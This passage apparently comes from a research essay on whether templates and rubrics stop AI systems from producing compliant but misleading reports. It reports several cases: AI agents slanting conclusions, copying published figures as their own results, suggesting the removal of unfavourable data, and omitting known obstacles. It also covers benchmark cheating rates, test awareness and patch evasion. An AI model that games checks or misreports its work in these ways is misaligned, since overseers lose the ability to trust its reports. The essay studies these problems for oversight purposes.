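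The judges were also all language models. The researchers compared their decisions on individual criteria with those of medical and science experts and found reasonable agreement, but they didn't check the overall preferences against experts. They trained only one model per configuration, so how much the results vary between runs is unknown. The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, and testing it directly would require retraining the model with different weights on the criteria. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and the absence of faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. That doesn't show that training on such rubrics would be safer, because the researchers tested the same trained model on different questions.

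The experiment is still the most direct evidence for step 2 of the argument, that pressure towards approval selects for misleading reports. Its main limitation is that the model was answering questions rather than reporting on its own work, so it had no embarrassing result to hide. The model's answers became longer and less reliable, but nobody measured what readers came to believe.

The trained model also never saw its rubrics, whereas a presenter can usually read the template. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, the untrained medical model's score, by the panel's count, rose from 0.25 to 0.75. That was higher than the models trained with the weak verifier ever scored without seeing the rubric. A presenter who can read the requirements may therefore meet most of them without any training, which makes compliance an even weaker sign of the quality of the underlying work.

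### Agents that analyse data and draw conclusions

AI agents that run their own analyses are closer to the hospital's screening system. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two such agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policies. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already studied this question with the same data. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, carried out the analysis, and produced a table of estimates and a written conclusion.

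Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and another 20 with a prompt to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| Agent and prompt | Average share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
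| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to favour the hypothesis | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its usual conclusion reversed. A template that required every estimate would have produced much the same numbers under either prompt, but a very different conclusion. Similarly, in *JANUS*, an institution's goal changed the wording of summaries much more than the choice of facts. A board that read only the conclusions would have had a completely different impression of the evidence.

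Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance which results would count as support for the hypothesis. When the prompt favoured the hypothesis, only 8 of 20 did so, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

But their counts suggest that a rule offered little protection. Even if all 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis, at least 6 of the 18 favourable conclusions must have come from the 8 runs with one. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached a favourable conclusion. The rules may have become easier to satisfy. Strict rules, which required a certain number of outcomes to show the effect, appeared in six of the neutral plans and only two of the others. In one run, Claude Code introduced, after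 the fact, a rule that counted the direction of the effects, and 16 of the 18 pointed the right way. A template field for the decision rule would therefore not be enough if the presenter could fill it with a lenient one.

This prompt explicitly told the agent to pick favourable results, so Claude Code may simply have been obeying. Alizadeh and colleagues caution against reading its behaviour as deliberate deception. A weaker prompt, which told the agent that it believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws, had much less effect. Claude Code then reached a favourable conclusion in 5 runs and Codex in 4, and the differences from the neutral prompt could easily be due to chance. The study covers only one research question, but it shows that an agent can report nearly the same evidence and still draw the conclusion its user wants, and that another agent given the same instruction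 mostly does not.

In a companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked slightly older versions of the two agents to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Across 221 tasks from 54 papers, Claude Code was right 93.4% of the time and Codex 62.1%. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this.

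| What the agent had | Claude Code, correct on impossible tasks | Codex, correct on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Also the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The paper, and a prompt to match its results | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When given the paper, the agents sometimes copied its numbers and presented them as their own results. Codex did worse when also prompted to match the paper than when given the paper alone, but Claude Code did not. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless attribute much of the copying to that prompt. Each percentage is based on only 30 attempts, so small differences mean little.

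The copied numbers are false entries, which an overseer could detect by running the code again. But adding the same prompt to the paper also raised Codex's accuracy across all 221 tasks from 65.4% to 74.1%, largely because Codex gave up less often. Pressure to produce the expected answer did harm when there was no genuine answer to find, but it helped otherwise.

### An enforced template in commercial use

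In its everyday business, Meta has used a reporting template for an AI agent that helps staff with A/B tests. In these tests, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to make the agent's reports trustworthy. Fixed code calculates every number in the tables and figures. The software blocks any report that has an empty section or a table or figure that can't be traced to that code's output.

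The template seems to have worked well for what it covered. Reports became more consistent from one run to the next. When Meta had the same agent answer forum questions without a template or a requirement to trace its figures, a language model rated the answers noticeably less accurate. The forum questions may also have been harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the template.

Yet the people running the experiments usually wanted positive results, and "in a number of sessions" the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The template's checks wouldn't necessarily stop this. If someone removes three bad days and the fixed code analyses the rest, every figure in the report can still be traced to a real and correct calculation, even though the choice of days makes the report misleading.

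Daley and colleagues show that the problem arises in ordinary work, but they don't say how many sessions it affected or whether any of the suggestions led to a misleading report. They also point out that an agent makes each extra comparison take almost no effort, and every comparison is another chance of a false positive. An agent can test every week separately in seconds, which an analyst might once have lacked the time to do.

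In response, Meta now looks beyond the finished reports and audits completed sessions for signs that someone searched for a significant result, excluded data afterwards, or extended an experiment after seeing how it was going.

### Optimization that reduced reward hacking

More optimization doesn't always lead to more reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly rewrite the code that controlled how a research agent searched for solutions and what it kept in view. The agent's language model stayed the same. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, each of which scored higher than the best version so far.

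The researchers then had the agent speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, a kind of task that had played no part in the selection. The agent could see how fast each program ran in isolation. To check whether the gains were real, the researchers put the programs into the training code of three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained.

| Version of the agent | Reward hacking in 38 test cases |
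|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| After 47 rounds | 39% |
| After 85 rounds | 32% |
| Separate version built by human engineers | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% amounts to a drop from 21 cases to 12, so its exact size is uncertain. Srikanth and colleagues also didn't establish which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is an instruction in the final version reminding the model that its solutions would be checked with a private test and that it should prefer approaches that generalise.

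How the system chose its rewrites may matter more. The agent saw one set of scores while working on a task, but the system accepted or rejected each new version of the agent using separate scores from data the agent never saw. A trick that improved only the visible scores would not have helped a new version get accepted. This is a counterexample to the idea that optimization inevitably makes a system better at gaming its evaluation. Step 2 depends on misleading work winning approval more often than honest work, and the private scores removed that advantage here.

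A reporting template rarely provides this kind of protection. The presenter usually knows every field in advance and has seen all the data behind the report, so the overseer can't test the report against anything the presenter hasn't already seen.

Reports by newer models give another reason not to dismiss templates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had the relevant information and left it out of their reports.

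Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Telling a model to report obstacles is similar to adding a field for them to a template, so the result supports the usual argument for templates. This approach works for omissions that somebody has noticed and can describe, but a model required to mention a missing file could still understate how much the file matters.

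### Pressure, ability or disposition

These results could reflect how much pressure a system is under to win approval, how able it is to find gaps, or how disposed it is to use the gaps it finds. These explanations call for different remedies. An overseer worried about ability might refuse to rely on templates for the strongest models, while one worried about disposition would want to know how the developer trained the model.

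Pressure clearly has some effect. Mahmoud and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training, and the trained one did better on the rubric and worse on most other measures. But pressure doesn't reliably produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce it with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The research group found this harder than expected with reinforcement learning, and suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. In separate experiments that trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

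Models also differ widely on the same tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests for AI agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety found a similarly wide range with its benchmark, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the model with the next lowest rate and 78% for Grok. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an earlier comparison of 13 models, found lower rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. The rates evidently depend on the tasks, since Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate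 of 11% on CheatBench but 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests.

Greater ability alone can't explain how often models exploit gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, yet they cheated far less than some weaker ones. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

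The problem usually isn't that a model misunderstands what people want, either. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. METR found that the models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and rejected such strategies when asked about them. The difference between Claude Code and Codex in the immigration study also looks more like one of disposition than ability, since both agents could clearly write a favourable conclusion.

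Disposition seems to best explain the differences between models, though it depends partly on past pressure. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that models often learn reward hacking in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the task. OpenAI says that changes to its grading during reinforcement learning contributed to GPT-6 Astra's better alignment. Past pressure can therefore create a disposition that persists when a model later fills in a template, and developers can change it by changing what they reward. If a model is disposed to exploit gaps, its ability determines which ones it can find.

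Low cheating rates still call for some caution. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work. Also, even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

These benchmarks mostly measure rule-breaking, such as looking up a hidden answer or faking a result. A model could avoid all of that and still write the two misleading sentences to the hospital board, or slant its wording as the models in *JANUS* did. A low cheating rate gives an overseer good reason to trust that the required figures are real, but it is much weaker evidence that the report built from them gives a fair picture.

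## Patching a template and the nearest unblocked strategy

An overseer who notices a misleading report can patch the template by adding a requirement that would have ruled the report out. OpenAI's instruction to report obstacles was one such patch. Step 3 of the argument against relying on templates is that these patches move the problem without solving it.

### Yudkowsky's sequence of penalties

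The idea comes from the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher. In its main example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise every prohibited drug. It then starts thinking about how to develop a new drug that isn't prohibited.

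The programmers add a broader penalty for forcing any drug on people. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do so, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalise each plan in turn, and the AI goes back to helping people take out the rubbish. It seems safe until it can alter people's brains directly and stop anyone from editing its goals.

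In the article's notation, $U_i$ is the AI's objective in round $i$ and $X_i$ is the option it prefers. The programmers object to $X_i$ and add a penalty term $P_i$, so the new objective is

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

The AI now chooses something acceptable, but only until its range of options grows. Its new top-scoring option, $X_{i+1}$, closely resembles $X_i$ and differs just enough to avoid the penalty. They are similar because heroin scored well for making people feel happy, and a penalty on heroin doesn't change how the AI scores anything else with that effect.

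A template rule works much like a penalty if the overseer rejects every report that breaks it. Yudkowsky's sequence also suggests that a period with no observed evasions after a patch is weak evidence that the patch worked, since the next evasion may appear only when a more capable model starts writing the reports.

### Do the preconditions hold for reports?

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when a system searches for whatever serves a goal, so that blocking one option sends it to another. Report writing involves such a search when training, planning or repeated redrafting favors reports that win approval. A system that leaves something out from habit may not be searching this way. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, may have failed to mention missing files simply because its training rarely rewarded mentioning them. If so, an instruction could fix the problem permanently.

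Even clumsy behaviour can return in a similar form after it is blocked, though. Yudkowsky imagines a very early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. A model with a habit of playing down bad news could likewise switch to another kind of understatement when one is forbidden.

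The domain must also be rich, with more options than anyone can check. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants an AI to avoid the centre can check that no other square does the same job. By contrast, nobody can check every chemical or trick that has the same effect as heroin. Reports on the screening tool fall in between. A summary can be worded in countless flattering ways, but if someone verifies the figures, only so many flattering numbers are available, because every count of missed cases has to come from the same 14 patients.

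The last condition is that people can't specify exactly what they value. Chess is complicated, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its programmers can define a win exactly. The vaccine fridge is similar, since the hospital only wants to know whether it ever went above 8°C. But the hospital board has no exact definition of a fair picture of the screening tool.

Patching rules can create new loopholes when the people writing them have no exact definition of what they want. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's AI program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. It had an exact definition of winning, but the directors had none for the kind of fleet they wanted to see. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line, which the rules explicitly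 allowed. The directors then made swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one for a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

### Patching the screening report

Suppose the hospital board starts with no template and adds a rule each time it discovers that the AI system's last report misled it. The figures come from the trial described earlier, and the last two columns show what a trusting board member would conclude from each report.

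| Rule added | What the system reports | Missed cases avoided per 1,000 patients | Extra false alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "25% fewer missed cases" | Unclear | No information |
| Give counts and patient numbers | "At one site, missed cases fell from 4 in 250 patients to 1 in 250" | 12 | No information |
| Cover all sites | "Missed cases fell from 8 in 1,000 patients to 6 in 1,000" | 2 | No information |
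| Report harms | The same, plus "The tool harmed no patients" | 2 | 0 |
| Report false alarms | The same, plus "False alarms, the usual price of vigilance, rose from 50 to 120 per 1,000" | 2 | 70 |

The rule on counts makes the report worse for most readers. Having to print "8" and "6", which look unimpressive, might prompt a system to search for a better result, which it finds at the one site where the tool did well. A system that searched thoroughly would have used that site from the start, since a 75% fall sounds better than a 25% fall. The rule therefore points a lazy presenter towards an answer that passes, as the codex did for Bob in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. But the counts also let a careful reader see that the single-site claim rests on five missed cases. If the tool made no difference, five cases would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time.

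Requiring results from all sites clearly helps. The apparent benefit falls from 12 missed cases avoided per 1,000 patients to 2, and the system can no longer inflate it by choosing which sites to include. But the total still doesn't show that the whole improvement came from one site.

The rule on harms backfires. The system defines a harm as an injury caused directly by a software fault, finds none, and truthfully reports that. This definition excludes false alarms, even those that led to biopsies. The previous report didn't mention harms, so a board member might at least have asked about them. The new report appears to answer that question already, so it probably misleads the board more.

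Once the board explicitly requires the report to include false alarms, the system is left with the same two sentences it could send under a template modelled on CONSORT. They still mislead, but only through their wording and order, and a board member can now work out the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. The final report is much better than the first, although two of the four patches made the report worse.

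The helpful patches each named a fact the board needed. The rule on harms was broader and might have covered dangers that nobody had thought of, but it let the system decide what counted as a harm. The board could define harm itself, but it would then have to anticipate the dangers.

### How much a patch takes away

Patches have an advantage that Yudkowsky's example tends to obscure. Let $T_i(R)$ be the set of compliant reports with true entries after $i$ patches, with $p(r)$ again the probability that report $r$ wins approval. A new requirement can only remove reports from the set, so

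$$\max_{r \in T_{i+1}(R)} p(r) \;\le\; \max_{r \in T_i(R)} p(r)$$

A presenter that already finds the best available report can't gain from a patch. How much it loses, if anything, depends on how good its next-best option is.

Suppose the most effective misleading report raises a poor tool's chance of approval by 40 percentage points over an accurate report, and each patch removes the most effective misleading report left. If the next report is always half as effective as the last, five patches cut the advantage to just over 1 point. If it is always 95% as effective, five patches leave an advantage of about 31 points. Heroin and cocaine are close to the 95% case. The screening report may be closer to the 50% case, because after a few patches the system has few ways to mislead besides its choice of words.

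The inequality assumes that the overseer reads just as carefully after the patch. If the longer template makes a board read less carefully, $p(r)$ rises for every report, which can more than offset what the presenter lost. The harm field has this effect on a small scale.

Patches also depend on somebody noticing that a report was misleading. The cases that are easiest to notice get patched first, so the misleading reports that remain are increasingly ones that nobody catches. The number of misleading reports an overseer notices may therefore fall much faster than the actual number. For the same reason, the results on updating an objective over time are only partly reassuring.

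### Learning the point of the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested a way to stop the sequence. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common, which is that people don't want it to break vases. With enough varied examples, a system might infer restrictions that nobody had written down.

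Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this kind of learning because he thinks people's values are so complex that a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover them. That objection looks weaker for language models, which have already learned much of the relevant concept from their training text. Yun and colleagues found that models can often recognise spin when asked, and METR's results suggest that they can also recognise when an exploit is unwelcome. A capable model that saw the four patches to the screening report could presumably infer that the board wants a fair account of benefits and harms.

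But a system could learn from the patches either "don't mislead the board" or "don't mislead the board in ways it notices". Both lessons fit the patches equally well, because the board writes patches only for the misleading reports it has noticed. Armstrong saw a similar danger and asked whether a system could learn from patches without simply learning to manipulate the human. To teach the first lesson, an overseer would need to penalise some reports that readers would never have seen through on their own, and would need the record to find them.

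In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, wrote that a system that maximises something, with ad hoc penalties to exclude bad solutions, "looks totally doomed". He therefore thought it unlikely that anyone would build one, and expected reasonable people to work on better designs. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will search for the maximum of something in a rich domain. He expected that even Christiano's alternative, agents that act as an overseer would approve, would do so.

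Christiano's prediction has been only partly right. Developers train models to maximise scores on rubrics and repair the rubrics when problems appear. But they also change models' behaviour in other ways, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating suggests that a developer can do quite well without specifically blocking every exploit. Still, the comment is a weak objection to the case against templates, because if a design that needs endless patches is unworkable, an overseer has more reason not to rely on a patched template.

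### Listing what a report may contain

Yudkowsky would prefer AI systems to choose from a list of permitted strategies rather than from any strategy that isn't forbidden. Most reporting templates instead list what a report must contain and let the presenter add anything else.

A template that lists what a report may contain would be much stricter. For the screening tool, it might allow only a table of verified counts for each site. The system could not write "the usual price of vigilance", or use "just" or "safety net" as the models in *JANUS* did, so later patches would not have to ban such phrases one at a time.

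A list of permitted content also prevents an honest presenter from adding anything. If the table has no column for follow-up procedures, for instance, the board will never hear about biopsies after false alarms. A compromise would be to allow free text only for facts that count against the tool, but a system that gains from approval would have little reason to include them. The list also doesn't restrict choices made before the report, such as when to stop the trial or which comparison to run.

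Whether patches reduce misleading reports or merely replace one kind with another is partly an empirical question, and people have long been patching the rules for human reports.

### Company earnings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became US law in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. One of its main aims was to stop companies from manipulating their reported profits. A company can manipulate profits through accruals, the part of its profit that it hasn't yet received in cash. Accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. A company can also change the business itself, for instance by cutting advertising or offering discounts that bring sales forward, which accountants call real earnings management.

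Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, studied 8,157 non-financial companies between 1987 and 2005. They estimated the accruals to expect from each company's sales and fixed assets, and treated the rest as a sign of manipulation. These unexplained accruals grew until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and then fell. Among companies that only just avoided a loss, and so had probably managed their earnings, unexplained accruals averaged 7.3% of assets before the Act and 5.2% after it. Real earnings management instead declined before the Act and rose afterwards.

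The change matters for templates because real earnings management produces true figures. If a company cuts its advertising to reach a target, it does make the profit it reports. Investors who take that profit as a sign of a healthy business may be mistaken, but an auditor has no false estimate to correct. The companies seem to have moved from entries that a checker could challenge to reports that comply but still mislead. Cohen and colleagues think they did so because real methods are harder to detect. In an earlier survey that the paper quotes, 80% of managers said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research or advertising, to meet an earnings target.

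Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell whether total earnings management fell. They also don't credit the Act alone for the fall in accruals, since the scandals made investors, auditors and managers more careful. Their combined index of real earnings management is also flawed. It adds abnormal discretionary spending to abnormal production costs and cash flow, so a cut in advertising lowers the index, even though it should detect such cuts. Taken separately, though, production costs rose after the Act and discretionary spending fell, as expected if companies were managing earnings in this way.

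A later study by Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, replicated the original paper with "mixed success". It supported many of the original conclusions, but found that the trends depended on some choices in the research design and that the tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the Act. Where companies did switch, the new method may have done more damage than changing accounting estimates, which doesn't cut the research budget. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports that the increase in real earnings management reduced the value of firms, and that investors were slow to notice.

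### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers is a more vivid example. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet along with the debt. Lehman also used a version called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. It relied on the larger margin to record the deal as a sale.

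Lehman then used the cash to pay off other debts, which made it look less indebted on the day it drew up its accounts. Suppose a bank has $340 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity, a leverage ratio of 17. If it "sells" $40 billion of securities and pays off debts with the proceeds, the ratio falls to 15. Lehman usually bought the securities back after seven to ten days, and its debts rose again. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, the account by a court-appointed examiner of the bank's collapse, gives the effect at the end of three successive quarters:

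| Quarter | Repo 105 deals | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| First quarter of 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter of 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's leverage fell over these months, but it was always higher than investors believed. In its papers, Lehman's auditor treated a change of 0.1 in the leverage ratio as significant, and Repo 105 lowered the reported ratio by 1.7 to 1.9.

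Lehman's use of Repo 105 looks like a search for the nearest unblocked strategy. Brian Bushee, an accounting professor quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, traces the method to the accounting standard. No US law firm would give Lehman an opinion that the deals were true sales, so Lehman obtained one under English law and moved securities to its London subsidiary to do the deals there. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, and Valukas concluded that its purpose was to improve the published figures.

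The Lehman case isn't a clear example of a compliant report, however. Valukas did not decide whether the deals met the accounting standard, and he found that Lehman's accounts wrongly described all its repos as loans. We also can't tell from one bank how common such evasion was. Lehman's staff believed that by late 2007 no other large investment bank was still doing it.

The case also gives some support to broad rules. Even if the standard allowed Lehman to record a sale, companies had a separate duty to describe known obligations that were likely to have a material effect on their finances. Valukas found enough evidence to argue in court that Lehman had breached this duty. A general duty can therefore cover an evasion that the specific rule missed, if someone other than the presenter decides what the duty means. In Lehman's case, an outsider made that judgment only after the bank had failed.

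### Outcomes in clinical trials

Under CONSORT's rule against outcome switching, researchers may change a trial's outcomes after it starts as long as they declare the change. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. The textbook chapter mentioned earlier mistakenly gives the number as 76. The trial reports correctly presented 76% of the primary outcomes that researchers had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

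Fifty-eight trials broke the rule. The team wrote to the journals about each one, and they published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Although the *New England Journal* officially endorsed CONSORT, it replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

These results provide little evidence about displacement, because nobody had effectively blocked the original strategy and the researchers had no need to look for the nearest unblocked one. Goldacre and colleagues also didn't assess whether the changes made the treatments look better, although a review they cite found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers had checked.

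*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence that a rule can change what trials report. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

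Twelve of the later trials found significant benefits on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in 48% to 56% of the trials, about the same share as before 2000. That fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from doing this.

But much else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, and mention that routine care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. A change in what the trials measured may also have contributed. In their tables, ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as artery narrowing, blood pressure or weight, which are easier to change than death rates, and only four of the 25 later trials used a measure of this kind. This can't explain the whole decline, because successes also fell among trials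 whose primary outcome was death or a disease event, from roughly 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The later success rate is also low compared with that of the very large trials reviewed in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, where 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

The fall is large enough that registration probably contributed to it, but some of the misleading reporting may have moved to other parts of the papers. An author could still emphasise the 12 positive findings on other outcomes, and many of the registered acupuncture trials still had spin in their abstracts. The choice of outcome also matters a great deal, even when researchers make it in advance. In one of the two later successes, the treatment improved the thickness of an artery wall, but it didn't reduce deaths or cardiovascular events, and patients who received it had more adverse events.

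### Preregistration with and without a detailed plan

Economists can preregister a trial by filling in a short form. They can also attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their hypotheses and how they will test them. Because the plan is optional, researchers can compare a loose rule with a stricter one. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

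If researchers adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant, too many results will fall just on the significant side of the 5% threshold and too few just on the other side. The team therefore compared the number of results on each side, close to the threshold. They also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one.

| Type of trial | Estimated chance of publication for a significant result, relative to a non-significant one |
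|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered, all | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

Preregistration alone made no detectable difference on either measure. Among preregistered trials, the share of results on the significant side of the 5% threshold was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a plan, but there was no such difference at the 10% threshold.

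The loose rule was easy to satisfy, since a researcher could enter "health outcomes" where a useful plan would specify the incidence of cardiac arrest. Brodeur and colleagues found that 74% of the results in trials with vague registrations concerned a registered outcome, compared with 68% in trials with specific ones. A reader who judged researchers by how closely they kept to their registrations would therefore have rated those with vague registrations slightly higher. The American Economic Association's journals have required researchers to register field experiments since 2018, but researchers can comply by registering after the trial has ended. Only 35% of the results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended.

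The table makes the benefit of a detailed plan look more certain than it is. Careful researchers may be more likely to write one, and in the test around the 5% threshold, trials with plans did no better than trials that weren't preregistered. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that the association might not hold if journals required plans, because some researchers would then write them only to comply.

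### Fewer misleading reports or different ones

None of these studies measured the total number of misleading reports before and after a rule, so any conclusion is tentative. The trial evidence suggests a reduction in one important kind of misleading report, the claim that a treatment succeeded on a main outcome chosen afterwards. Spin in the abstract is a poor substitute for such a claim, because readers can still find the disappointing main result. In accounting, cutting advertising was a much closer substitute for adjusting estimates, because a company could report the same profit either way and investors had a harder time telling that anything was wrong when it cut advertising.

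This supports the modest form of step 3, that patches don't end the problem, but not the stronger claim that they only move it elsewhere. A patch seems most likely to bring a lasting gain when it settles a particular choice before the presenter knows the results, someone enforces it, and the next-best evasion is much less persuasive.

Many evasions also have a financial cost for human presenters. Companies gave up useful spending, and Lehman paid extra for each Repo 105 deal. An AI system can reword a summary or redefine a harm with almost no effort, and can try hundreds of versions before it submits one. Patching the wording of AI reports will therefore probably shift more misleading reporting into other forms than the human record suggests, while a rule that requires a particular verified figure should be harder to evade.

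## Templates written by adversaries or independent parties

The hospital board fixed its template only after each misleading report. It could instead pay someone to attack the template first, so that most of the fixes are in place before the AI system writes anything. It could also have the template designed by people who gain nothing if the tool is approved. These are separate approaches, though defenders of templates often treat them as one. A neutral committee may never test its template, and a vendor with a large stake may attack its own thoroughly.

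### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this kind of attack for the rubrics that developers use in training. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model first writes a rubric for a question. An attacker model then writes a complete answer that meets every criterion but substantially fails the task. If a verifier model passes the answer and a judge model rates the fault as real and serious, a repair model rewrites the criteria. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer model finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds, or until three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change.

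In one of the paper's examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the repair model adds a check.

The researchers measured a rubric's quality by taking pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and counting how often the rubric scored the better one higher. The table gives the average over nine test sets.

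| How the models produced the rubric | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| One draft, no attack | 70.1% |
| Best rival method | 74.0% |
| The attacker only describes possible faults | 71.7% |
| The attacker writes passing answers without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little, but requiring the attacker to produce an answer that cheated led to a large gain. The rubrics also hardly grew, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. This counts against the worry that patching must make rubrics ever longer.

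Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on rubrics from several methods. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and the models trained on RubricArmor rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The gains held after correcting for length and formatting, which the researchers call indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

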